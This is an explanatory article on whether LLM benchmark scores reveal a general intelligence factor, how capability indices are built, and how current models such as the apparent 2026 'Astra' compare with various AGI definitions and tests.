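Burnell and colleagues interpreted their three factors as comprehension, language modelling (predicting the next token) and reasoning. Models trained to follow instructions tended to score higher on reasoning but lower on language modelling, which is hard to explain if there is only one ability. However, the three-factor model fitted the data poorly, as the researchers expected with so few language models. A second statistical method produced much the same three groups.

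Ilić and Gignac found a stronger general factor in language models than is usually found in people, with an average correlation of 0.73 between tests. They had expected four narrower abilities beneath it, but the statistical model with those four abilities failed, and they chose another structure after exploring the data. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), they matched tests to human abilities based on the tests' descriptions, which are weak evidence of what the tests measure in a language model.

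Their tests were also narrow. Nine of the twelve came from MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, and none tested spatial ability. Scores on the three sets of knowledge questions correlated with one another at 0.98 or more, so the sets were almost the same test. Ilić and Gignac accept that this may have inflated the general factor. But they point out that people's scores on verbal tests alone correlate at only 0.55 to 0.60 on average.

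The *ADELE technical blog* says that studies disagree on whether there is one factor or three because their analyses don't meet the preconditions of factor analysis, such as using tests that cover most aspects of intelligence. The two results may also be partly compatible. Burnell and colleagues' three factors correlated with one another at 0.22 to 0.51, so a more general factor could explain those correlations, as in many theories of human intelligence.

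### Training compute

Ruan and colleagues offer a simple explanation for why scores rise together. They grouped models into families, such as the Llama 2 models, whose members differ in size but share much the same training recipe. Within a family $f$, a model's position $S$ on each main component follows its training compute $C$, the number of calculations used to train it:

$$S \approx \theta_f \log C + \nu_f$$

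The constants $\theta_f$ and $\nu_f$ describe how efficiently the family turns compute into higher scores. Each tenfold increase in compute adds about the same amount to $S$. For the first component, this relationship accounted for more than 90 per cent of the variation within each family.

A larger model with more training can learn more algebra and more history from the same collection of text. Its scores in both subjects will rise even if learning one does not help it learn the other.

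### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research organisation Epoch AI uses the correlation between benchmarks to build a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It is useful because old benchmarks become too easy for new models, and developers rarely run new benchmarks on old models. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, had only 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. They connected these scores with a logistic model:

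$$\text{score}(m,b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

Here $C_m$ is the capability of model $m$, $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark $b$, and $\alpha_b$ sets how steeply scores rise with capability. When capability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50 per cent. A computer finds the values that best fit all the known scores.

The researchers fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande, a test of understanding ambiguous sentences, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. GPT-5 at high reasoning effort has a capability of 2.65, so its expected score on WinoGrande is $1/(1 + e^{-2.65})$, or 93 per cent. The original GPT-4, at 1.60, should score 83 per cent. On a hypothetical benchmark with the same slope and a difficulty of 2.65, their expected scores would be 50 and 26 per cent, so the harder test separates the two models better.

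The published index stretches this scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150. Epoch AI compares it to an IQ test but warns that a single score means nothing without the scores of other models. It also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, and notes that a highly specialised model may get a low general score even if it is very capable in its own field.

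Small differences between models' scores may not reflect real differences in ability. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) analyses more than 4,000 models from a public leaderboard and warns that such scores contain a lot of measurement noise.

The index can't prove that models have one general ability, because its formula assumes that a single number describes each model. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't strictly true. The formula's fit is still informative. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, it accounted for an average of 81 per cent of the variation. Some of the errors followed a pattern. Claude models did better than predicted on the programming test SWE-bench Verified, and several of them did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images.

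### What remains after the main component

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies principal component analysis to the data behind the index, without assuming a single ability. The first component accounted for about half the variance, less than in the earlier studies, perhaps because these benchmarks were more varied. It gave positive weights to all the benchmarks listed. The analysis also estimated missing scores from those of similar models, which may have made the data look more uniform than it was.

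The second component was barely larger than chance would produce. Models scored highly on it if they were good at office and computer tasks but relatively weak at vision and very hard mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all Claude models and the five lowest were all OpenAI models, so Epoch AI named the component "Claudiness".

Epoch AI describes two worlds that could produce these results. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so a developer who improves that ability improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are independent, but customers want many of them and developers work on each one separately. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

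Claudiness is slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic had concentrated on programming agents and this had not made its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. But the models in this analysis date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may show a different pattern.

### Newer models and broader tests

Benchmark scores can correlate just because the models were released at different times. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks from different categories, such as mathematics and coding, and 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category. But it cautions that models released years apart will rank in the same order on almost any benchmark. This is why leaving out the two oldest models in the invented table weakened the correlation between algebra and contracts scores.

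Krakauer reduced this problem by analysing models from different periods separately, using four benchmarks. The first component accounted for 92 per cent of the variance among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80 per cent among seven from the next six months, and 64 per cent among four released after that. He suggests that reasoning models brought more specialisation.

These samples are too small to establish a trend, as he acknowledges. Data on four models can have at most three components, so the largest always accounts for at least a third of the variance. The leading models were also close to the maximum score on some of the benchmarks, so the differences between their scores there were mostly noise.

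Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, used a much larger sample of 156 models and again found one general factor across ten benchmarks. They then gave ten recent models tests that psychologists use on people. In one test, the player opens boxes to find hidden tokens and has to avoid boxes that can't contain one. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.41 out of 1 on the easy version with images, although it could see a record of its earlier moves. People averaged 0.96 without that record.

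GPT-5's score on the box task rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when the researchers added a text description to the images, although the text contained no new information. A strong general factor can therefore coexist with large gaps in ability, especially if the benchmarks used to calculate it rarely test the weak areas.

### Does a common factor show general intelligence?

In Ilić and Gignac's data, scores on a set of mathematics questions correlated at 0.84 with scores on questions about law, business ethics and philosophy. Yet when Hu and colleagues trained a small model on mathematics, its score on legal questions hardly changed. Both results can be true, because the correlation is across different models, while Hu and colleagues compared one model before and after training. A difference between models, such as the resources used to train them, could raise scores in both subjects even if learning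 mathematics doesn't improve a model's answers about law.

Money is only one possible common cause. Krakauer points out that developers train their models on overlapping collections of web text and try to improve scores on well-known benchmarks. Companies also design each new model to beat the previous one, which is not true of human test-takers.

A factor found across many models also can't show how any one of them works. A single model has only one score on each benchmark, so there is nothing to correlate. Two models could have the same general score even if one used shared representations for algebra and law and the other had learned the two subjects separately.

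Defenders of a general ability can reply that the factor predicts results on tasks that weren't used to calculate it. Ruan and colleagues accurately predicted GPT-4's performance as an agent from simpler benchmarks, using only models weaker than GPT-3.5 to fit the relationship. Ho and colleagues' capability estimates accounted for 85 per cent of the variation in METR's time horizons, on a logarithmic scale. These results make the factor useful for forecasting, but they are weaker evidence about its cause, since models with more training compute would probably do better on the new tasks too.

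Improvement isn't confined to the benchmarks that companies advertise, as it might be if developers simply trained for well-known tests. Ho and colleagues estimated capabilities separately from benchmarks whose results leading laboratories had published and from those whose results they had not. The published group gave estimates only 0.12 units higher, equal to between two and three months of progress, and the difference was not statistically significant. But developers may still train on similar kinds of task, so this result doesn't establish transfer to new kinds.

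Correlated scores justify ranking models by general ability, just as they do for people. Human *g* also rests on correlations, and psychologists haven't agreed on a mechanism for it, so it seems unfair to ask for more from machines. Krakauer accepts that, in strictly psychometric terms, AI models exhibit general intelligence. But correlated scores don't show that a model can learn unfamiliar work. Ilić and Gignac leave open whether their factor represents intelligence or "artificial general achievement", meaning expertise acquired in training.

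Epoch AI suggests finding an uncontaminated benchmark that measures something unusual, then checking whether it correlates with the general component. A strong correlation would favour the view that one general ability underlies the scores, because developers couldn't have prepared for the test. Such a benchmark is hard to find because outsiders don't know what a model was trained on, so they can't tell what is unusual for it. For the same reason, they can't be sure that the hidden games of ARC-AGI-3 are unusual for a model.

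## Which definitions of general intelligence do current systems meet?

Benchmark scores can rank models by general ability, but they can't show whether any model has enough of it to count as AGI, because the threshold depends on the definition. Some definitions base it on paid work, and others on the performance of skilled adults or the abilities psychologists test in people. Current systems meet only the least demanding of these, and several definitions require tests that nobody has run on the newest models. The formulas of Legg and Hutter and of Chollet can't settle the question, because they use quantities that nobody can calculate for a large language model.

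The earliest definitions are too vague to apply. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) traces the term "artificial general intelligence" to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, who used it for systems usable in almost any operation that would otherwise need human intelligence. The definition in a 2007 book, *Artificial General Intelligence*, includes "a reasonable degree" of self-understanding and the ability to learn to solve problems unknown when the system was made. GPT-6 Astra arguably has that ability, since it learned games that were hidden from its developers, but nobody has said how much self-understanding is reasonable.

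### Most economically valuable work

OpenAI's charter, published in 2018, defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. A system that only assists employees or matches human performance doesn't qualify. The charter makes no exception for physical work, so a literal reading includes nursing and bricklaying.

"Most" is also ambiguous, because it could refer to the number of tasks or to the hours spent on them. If AI outperformed people at 60 of the 100 tasks in an economy, but those 60 took up only 30 per cent of working hours, it would be better at most work by the first measure but not by the second.

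The published evidence doesn't show that current systems meet the definition on either reading. On the Remote Labor Index, which covers only freelance projects done on a computer, the best agent in July 2026 matched or beat the paid professional on 16.1 per cent of projects. GPT-6 Astra came out later. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) lists OpenAI's own scores for it, including 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of long office tasks, and 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench. Neither score compares Astra with human workers across the economy.

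OpenAI and Microsoft have also reportedly considered a financial test, under which an AI would count as AGI if it could generate $100 billion in profit. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues object in *A Definition of AGI* (2025) that a narrow technology, such as the iPhone, can be very profitable.

### Levels of AGI

*Levels of AGI* (2023), by Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, replaces a single threshold for AGI with a grid of performance and generality. Performance is how a system compares with people at a given task, and generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches a target level, as quoted in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025).

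*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) gives thresholds for levels of AI performance. A Competent system performs at the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most tasks, an Expert at the 90th, and a Virtuoso at the 99th. A Superhuman system outperforms all humans, and Emerging AGI is the level below Competent. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, counts as a Virtuoso, but a narrow one. According to *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024), a general system must handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

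The scheme has no fixed list of tasks, so a system's level depends on which tasks the evaluator chooses. Suppose a model reaches the level of the median skilled adult on seven of ten office tasks and the 90th percentile on four of those seven. It is rated Competent but not Expert. If the evaluator replaces three of the seven with animation, video editing and floor plans, and the model falls below the median on all three, the same model drops to Emerging because it now reaches the median on only four of the ten tasks.

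Kasirzadeh and Gabriel report that systems from around 2024 reached only Emerging AGI. Astra is much stronger. It scored 97.6 per cent on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, and beat the human baseline on most levels of ARC-AGI-3. But that baseline comes from beginners rather than skilled adults, and the freelance results suggest agents still fall below professionals on most complete projects. No one has published percentiles for Astra on a representative set of tasks, so a Competent rating would be a guess.

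The grid also doesn't capture degrees of breadth. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticised it for treating generality as either narrow or general, and proposed five levels of breadth. On that scale, a system that does a third of office work well would get a different rating from one that only plays Go.

The research firm Forrester also uses the word "competent", but requires much less. *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* describes four stages, the first of which requires a system to work within a specific domain under close supervision, carry out related tasks over days, and notice gaps in its knowledge. Forrester says Astra meets this stage, though it notes that the model loses what it learns in a session when the session ends. Forrester published its criteria 13 months earlier, so it didn't fit them to Astra. Still, a system confined to one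 domain would be classed as narrow on the Levels of AGI grid.

### Ten abilities from human psychology

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as an AI that can match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They take their list of abilities from Cattell–Horn–Carroll (CHC) theory, which is based on a century of factor analysis of human test scores. The theory arranges abilities in a hierarchy, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as memory below it, and many narrow abilities at the bottom.

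They selected ten broad abilities and gave each 10 points. The total is the sum, so 100 per cent means AGI.

| Ability | What it covers | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Understanding and producing text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving new kinds of problem | 0 | 7 |
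| Working memory | Holding and changing information in mind | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Retaining new information | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge fluently and accurately | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Interpreting and producing images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm and music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
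| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

The score for each ability is the sum of scores for narrower ones. Reasoning, for instance, has 2 points for deduction, 4 for induction, 2 for understanding what other people know and believe, and 1 each for planning and adaptation. GPT-5 lost 2 of the 4 induction points and the adaptation point, which tests whether a model can infer an unstated sorting rule from being told "right" or "wrong".

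GPT-4 scored zero on four of the ten abilities, while GPT-5 scored zero on only one, long-term memory storage. GPT-5 also scored zero on narrower tests of visual reasoning, auditory working memory, rhythm and musical judgement, and got none of the 4 points for avoiding hallucinations. On speed, it earned points only for reading, writing and arithmetic.

These scores are for a model released in August 2025, and much better ones have followed. A copy of the project page from August 2026 still showed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, so Hendrycks and colleagues have published no total for Astra or any other 2026 model. Astra's results on unfamiliar games suggest it would do better at reasoning, but full marks there would add only 3 points to GPT-5's total. GPT-5 missed 43 points, 22 of them for the three kinds of memory and 17 for vision, hearing and speed.

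A newer product might still score zero for memory storage, depending partly on what counts as remembering. In one sample test, the system must recall an address mentioned earlier in the day, which software could do by saving notes. Hendrycks and colleagues regard long prompts and document search as workarounds that hide a missing ability, and suggest an add-on that keeps adjusting the model's weights. But a user who gets the right address may not care whether the system stored it in notes or in its weights.

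### Should the ten abilities count equally?

Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that weighting the abilities equally is a choice. An older list of CHC abilities, reproduced in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), treats memory storage and retrieval as a single ability. If storage and retrieval shared one weight, GPT-5's total would rise from 57 to about 61 per cent. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) also draws on CHC theory but gives half the weight to sensing and movement, so a model without a body could score no more than 50 per cent, however well it reasoned.

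A more serious objection is that a sum lets strengths make up for failures. Hendrycks and colleagues give the case of a system with 90 per cent overall and zero for memory storage, which would have a kind of amnesia. They recommend publishing the ten separate scores along with the total. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes a stricter average instead:

$$\text{AGI}_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

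Here $s_i$ is the score on ability $i$, from 0 to 100, and $p$ sets how far strengths can offset weaknesses. The formula gives the ordinary average when $p$ is 1, the geometric mean when $p$ is 0, and the harmonic mean when $p$ is −1. The last two fall below the ordinary average when scores are uneven. A system that scores 90 on one ability and 10 on another has an ordinary average of 50, a geometric mean of 30 and a harmonic mean of 18, while a system that scores 50 on both gets 50 on all three.

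Fourati averages the results for all values of $p$ from −1 to 1, which gives 24 per cent for GPT-5 and 7 per cent for GPT-4. A true geometric mean is zero whenever any score is zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number, and the averages depend largely on its size. GPT-5's geometric mean is about 15 per cent with a replacement that matches the published calculation, but 39 per cent if the memory storage score is set to 1 per cent instead. Fourati also points out that 24 per cent is closer than the ordinary average to GPT-5's ARC-AGI-2 scores of 10 to 18 per cent, but the two scales are unrelated.

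### Should human tests define the categories?

CHC theory is at least independent of the dispute about AI, because psychologists developed it for other reasons. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* distinguishes the theory from the later decisions about how to adapt the tests, weight them and set a pass mark. It also notes that the definition doesn't specify whether a system may wait for a prompt or must act on its own.

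The categories describe how people differ from one another, and models may differ in other ways. Repeating a list of digits is hard for a person but trivial for a model that has the list in its prompt. GPT-5 also lost points for slow reactions and slow mouse movements, which seem to have little to do with intelligence. A deaf adult would lose most of the points for hearing, yet nobody would conclude that she lacked general intelligence. A score of 100 per cent may therefore be good evidence of human-like breadth, but requiring it for general intelligence is too strict.

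The selection also leaves out smell, touch and movement, because Hendrycks and colleagues want to measure the mind rather than its sensors and limbs. That is reasonable for a language model, but somewhat inconsistent with awarding points for a natural-sounding voice.

### Google DeepMind's cognitive framework

Burnell and colleagues published their framework in March 2026, partly because they thought earlier efforts covered too little of human cognition and lacked solid comparisons with people. They list eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing about and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. Two more, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

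Evaluators first give the system a broad set of private, independently checked tests for each of ten faculties. They then give the same tests, with the same instructions and tools, to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. Finally, they calculate the percentage of these adults that the system outperforms on each faculty, which gives a profile of ten percentiles instead of one total score.

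Burnell and colleagues evaluate the whole system, including its built-in tools. This could give a product credit for saved notes that Hendrycks and colleagues would call a workaround. Another drawback is that when a system looks up a historical date, the test measures search rather than memory.

The framework has no official pass mark, but its examples include a system above the human median on all ten faculties. If people's scores on the faculties are normally distributed and correlate at 0.5, about the usual figure for mental tests, only one adult in 11 is above the median on all ten. The rest are below the median on at least one faculty, which would count as a significant weakness in a machine under the framework.

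No current system has been shown to meet or fail the framework, because all the published profiles are hypothetical. Burnell and colleagues found large gaps in the available tests for learning, metacognition, attention and social cognition. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced a public competition to build the missing tests.

### Tests that Astra has and hasn't taken

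On 10 September 2026, the AGI Society compared Astra with tests that researchers have proposed over the decades and concluded that no generally accepted test for AGI exists. Toby Walsh, quoted in Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here*, doubts that a single test is possible for something meant to be general.

Astra has been tested directly on ARC-AGI-3 and on several benchmarks of mathematics, computer use and professional work. Besides the results above, it scored 57.9 per cent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, 59.3 per cent on Agents' Last Exam and 57.2 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam with tools. ARC Prize ran the ARC-AGI-3 test independently, but most of the other figures come from OpenAI.

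The Society relies on evidence from earlier GPT models for two famous tests. One is Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass as a person in typed conversation. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* describes a 2025 version in which people chatted for five minutes with GPT-4.5 and another person, then guessed which was human. Astra might do as well, but a short test of an older model can't establish that it would.

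The other is the original Lovelace Test, which asks whether a machine can create something its designers can't explain. Lovelace 2.0, the later storytelling test, dropped this condition. The original test suits language models poorly because designers can't fully trace how a network with billions of weights produces even an ordinary sentence.

Some proposed tests require the machine to have a physical body. In the coffee test, described in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, a machine has to enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee. Nobody appears to have run this test with Astra. The Society also lists the Robot Student Test and benchmarks for robots and self-driving cars, and says that Astra has not been directly evaluated on some of the proposed dimensions.

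The Society also warns against combining the achievements of different systems. OpenAI's proposed proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, came from an internal model more capable than Astra. Astra only helped to formalise and verify the proof, so the discovery can't count towards Astra's generality.

### The ten tasks of Marcus and Brundage

At the end of 2024, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage bet on what AI could do by the end of 2027. They chose ten tasks and agreed that success on eight would be strong evidence of generality. The table compares each task with the closest published evidence, none of which comes from a trial under the bet's terms.

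| Task | Nearest evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a new film and explain its plot and characters | GPT-5 got 1 of 4 points for visual working memory, which includes long videos | Untested |
| Understand a new novel beyond its literal text | Earlier models got worse at finding plot holes as stories grew longer | Untested |
| Write engaging short biographies without inventing facts | GPT-5 got no points for avoiding hallucinations | Untested on newer models |
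| Learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours | Astra learned the hidden ARC-AGI-3 games, which are simple and turn-based | Partial evidence |
| Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | GPT-5's hallucination score is the only related result here | Untested |
| Reliably write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code | OpenAI's agents completed 35% of research tasks lasting four to eight hours | Not shown |
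| Write books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize | GPT-5.5 scored below 8% on leaving a mystery unresolved | Not shown |
| Write screenplays good enough for an Oscar | GPT-4 Turbo's film synopses scored about half as high as a novelist's for creativity | Not shown |
| Make discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize | OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof still needed independent scrutiny in September 2026 | Not shown |
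| Turn arbitrary written proofs into a form software can check | Astra helped to formalise the Navier–Stokes proof | Partial evidence |

When Astra came out, Marcus wrote in a post quoted in *On Progress Toward AGI* that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten. He is a party to the bet, so his judgment isn't independent, but the evidence doesn't clearly contradict it.

Forrester objects that several of the tasks describe superintelligence. Prize-winning books, screenplays and discoveries are beyond nearly everyone. Passing requires eight of the ten tasks, and therefore at least one of these three, so almost any person would fail. Failing is therefore weak evidence that a system lacks general intelligence. Performance on the more ordinary tasks, such as following a film or writing a biography without making things up, is better evidence, and researchers could test systems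 on them now.

### The definitions compared

| Definition or test | What it requires | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Outperforming humans at most economically valuable work, with high autonomy | Best agent matched professionals on 16.1% of freelance projects in July 2026 | Unmet |
| Levels of AGI: Emerging | A wide range of non-physical tasks, below the Competent level | Systems from around 2024 already had this rating | Met |
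| Levels of AGI: Competent | The median skilled adult's performance on most such tasks | Astra excels at mathematics and new games, but agents do poorly on whole projects | Untested as a whole |
| Forrester's first stage | Useful work in one domain under close supervision | Forrester's own assessment of Astra | Met, according to Forrester |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | 100% across ten human abilities | GPT-5 scored 57% in 2025; no published total for 2026 models | Unmet by GPT-5, untested on newer models |
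| Google DeepMind's framework | Matching adults across ten faculties, with no set pass mark | Only hypothetical profiles | Untested |
| Imitation game | Passing as human in typed conversation | A five-minute version with GPT-4.5 | Untested on Astra |
| Coffee test | Making coffee in a stranger's home | No known attempt with Astra | Untested |
| Marcus and Brundage | Eight of ten tasks | Partial evidence for two | Unmet |

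## What are the arguments that general intelligence has or has not arrived?

People who accept the same test results still disagree about whether AGI has arrived. Some disagree about what the term means, which no experiment can settle. Others disagree about what current systems can do beyond the tests they have taken, and further results could show who is right. Most arguments mix the two disputes.

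*Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, 2023) distinguishes prescriptive criticisms from empirical ones. A prescriptive criticism demands that a machine be built in a particular way, even if one built differently passes every test. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig reply that passing the test should be enough, and that anyone who disagrees should improve the test. An empirical criticism predicts that the present method won't work, and it is proved wrong once a system built with that method passes a well-made test.

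### One training task, many abilities

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, and the computer scientist Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that ChatGPT and its rivals already had the most important parts of AGI.

1. A narrow system does only the tasks its developers trained it for, while a general system can also do tasks they never thought of.
2. A language model trains on one task, predicting text, but can then do almost any task that someone can describe in words.
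3. Language models therefore have general intelligence, despite their many flaws.

The second premise relies on in-context learning. In one of their examples, the prompt defines "equiantonyms" as opposites with the same number of letters and asks for some without providing any. They also point to the range of subjects, media and languages that models handle, and to translation between two languages with no example translations in the training data.

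Musser reports that Agüera y Arcas now calls language an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a system that masters it gains much broader abilities. This isn't true of people, who can lose their language through brain damage and still play chess or do mathematics. Agüera y Arcas replies that language models don't separate language from reasoning so cleanly.

The essay compares these models to ENIAC, the 1945 machine now regarded as the first general-purpose electronic computer. ENIAC was slow and unreliable but could run many kinds of program. The comparison also exposes a weakness in the argument, because a language model can accept an instruction and then fail to follow it, whereas a computer with enough time and memory will carry out any correct program.

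Agüera y Arcas and Norvig made a testable claim when they wrote that the models were competent at nearly any information task that people can do, provided it can be put into words and the performance measured. That was too generous in 2023, when GPT-4 did far worse at addition in base 9 than in base 10. Reasoning models have since learned unfamiliar games, so the claim fits later models better than the ones it was written about.

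The condition about measurable performance also excludes some of the hardest work. No program can measure whether a research project was worth doing, and reviewers rejected both papers that Claude Opus 4.8 produced from open research questions.

The most serious objection is that a model may have a wide range of abilities only because its training text covers a wide range of tasks. The essay partly concedes this. A person who passes a law exam can usually do related legal work, but developers often tune a model to the kinds of question on the exam, so a model's pass is weaker evidence that it can do the related work.

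Agüera y Arcas and Norvig also argue that it is hard to name a date when AGI arrived. If a test of five-digit arithmetic gives credit only for perfect answers, small models score zero and larger ones suddenly succeed. If the test gives partial credit and includes some easier sums, scores rise gradually as models get larger. They conclude that general intelligence comes in degrees, although they see a real break between systems limited to set tasks and systems that can attempt new ones.

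### Judging machines as we judge people

In February 2026, *Nature* published an essay by Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, whose fields include philosophy, linguistics and computer science. They start from a common definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all cognitive tasks a human can do. *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, on Daily Nous, quotes the main steps of their argument.

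1. We judge that other people have general intelligence from how they behave, talk and solve problems, without looking inside their heads.
2. Machines should be judged by the same standard.
3. Current language models provide stronger evidence than we usually require of a person.
4. By reasonable standards, they therefore have general intelligence.

Johnson's account for the University of California describes three tiers of evidence. The first is basic literacy and ordinary conversation. In a Turing test in March 2025, people judged GPT-4.5 to be human 73 per cent of the time, more often than they did the actual humans. The second tier includes gold-medal performance at olympiads and solving PhD-level problems in several fields. The essay holds that leading models meet both tiers. The third tier, revolutionary scientific discovery, isn't required for general intelligence, because hardly any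 people meet it.

The philosopher Tim Maudlin objected on Daily Nous that behaviour can't define intelligence. In principle, a large enough table of stored replies could pass any typed test, but he thinks nobody would call the table intelligent. Legg and Hutter would call it intelligent, since their measure counts only success, so this part of the dispute is about what "intelligence" should mean.

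Maudlin also argues that what we know about how a machine was made should affect what we infer from its behaviour. A shopper can recognise real fruit at a glance, for example, but should look more closely after learning that many people make convincing imitations. An exam pass means less if the candidate trained on thousands of similar questions, so it needn't be unfair to ask a model for different evidence than we would ask of a person.

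If this is right, models should fail at things a person with the same exam results would find easy, and they do. For example, the research agents that did all the engineering for their papers also exceeded the page limit. But Astra's success in hidden games is hard to explain by anything like a table of stored replies, because nobody had published the solutions.

The essay's answers to other objections drew criticism too.

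- **Errors.** Chen and colleagues point out that people also have false memories and state them confidently. One commenter replied that a philosophy professor can usually say which questions she is unsure about, whereas a model's errors are unpredictable. Researchers can test this by comparing a model's stated confidence with its accuracy.
- **Goals.** The essay compares a model to the Oracle of Delphi, which could be intelligent although it only answered questions. Another commenter, Will Conner, thought that general intelligence might require forming new goals in new situations. The ARC-AGI-3 games test a small part of this. Astra had to discover what counted as winning, but the prompt had told it to win.
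- **Bodies.** The essay calls it human-centred bias to demand a body, and mentions Stephen Hawking, who communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. Daniel Story noticed that the essay's own definition is based on what humans can do. If controlling a body counts as one of those abilities, a disembodied alien could be highly intelligent and still not meet the definition.

Story's objection concerns the definition alone. Better robots wouldn't resolve it, because someone would still have to decide whether movement belongs on the list.

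### What Brockman and Huang meant

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters at Astra's launch on 3 September 2026 that he thought the company had reached AGI, but left readers to decide. OpenAI's official account didn't use the term, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026).

Reports differ on what he meant. AGI Society found no particular definition or test in his statement. The Next Web says he used the definition in OpenAI's charter, which the site describes as systems generally smarter than humans. But the charter refers to systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

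Brockman had been clearer in the spring, when he said he was "70 to 80% there", as R&D World reported. He expected AGI within a couple of years and described it as AI that could do almost any intellectual task on a computer, though still much better at some than others. On that definition, his claim in September amounts to this:

1. AGI is AI that can do almost any intellectual task people do on a computer.
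2. Astra can do almost any such task.
3. Astra is therefore AGI.

The second premise is a factual claim, and OpenAI's own figures don't support it well. Astra fails a lot of tasks on OSWorld 2.0 and AutomationBench for a system that can supposedly do nearly everything, although these results can't refute the premise without human scores for comparison.

In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, published around the launch, Brockman praised Alan Turing for replacing a vague question about intelligence with a definite test. Brockman's own claim is harder to assess because it doesn't include such a test.

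Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, wrote "AGI has arrived" on 6 September without defining the term. He had made a similar claim in March, after the podcaster Lex Fridman proposed an unusual test: whether AI could start a technology business and grow it to a value of $1 billion (Fortune, 2026). Huang thought AI had already reached that point, but he had in mind an app that goes viral and then fades. He put the chance of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero.

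A system can pass a business test like this without being generally intelligent, or fail it despite being so. A simple app might become briefly valuable through luck, and most intelligent people never start a billion-dollar company. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig had made a similar complaint about the AI executive Mustafa Suleyman's proposal to test whether an AI could turn $100,000 into $1 million online. They doubted that being capable was the same as being good at making money.

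According to TechSpot, Huang has also called AGI a senseless milestone and said it had already arrived for certain tasks. But AGI "for certain tasks" is hard to distinguish from narrow AI.

Huang benefits if people believe him, because Nvidia sells chips to OpenAI and invested $30 billion in the company in February 2026, but The Next Web acknowledges that this doesn't make his claim false. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus made a better objection within hours, that Huang had given no evidence and no definition. Forrester quotes this reply but criticises Marcus for answering Huang with the ten much harder tasks from his bet, rather than the definition he had helped to develop, which is based on ten human abilities.

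### The case against benchmark scores

Marcus also worked with Walter Quattrociocchi and Valerio Capraro on a reply to the *Nature* essay. The longer version, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* (Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, 2026), makes their case in four steps.

1. AGI originally meant flexible, reliable competence across many situations, including new ones.
2. High benchmark scores don't establish such competence, because developers can train for the benchmarks and very different processes can produce the same answers.
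3. The case for arrival rests largely on benchmark scores.
4. It therefore doesn't show that AGI has arrived.

To support the second step, they describe a 1964 experiment in which pigeons learned to pick out photographs containing people, including ones they hadn't seen. The birds had generalised, but this didn't show that they could reason about anything else. The Turing test has a similar problem, since chatbots have fooled judges with superficial conversational tricks.

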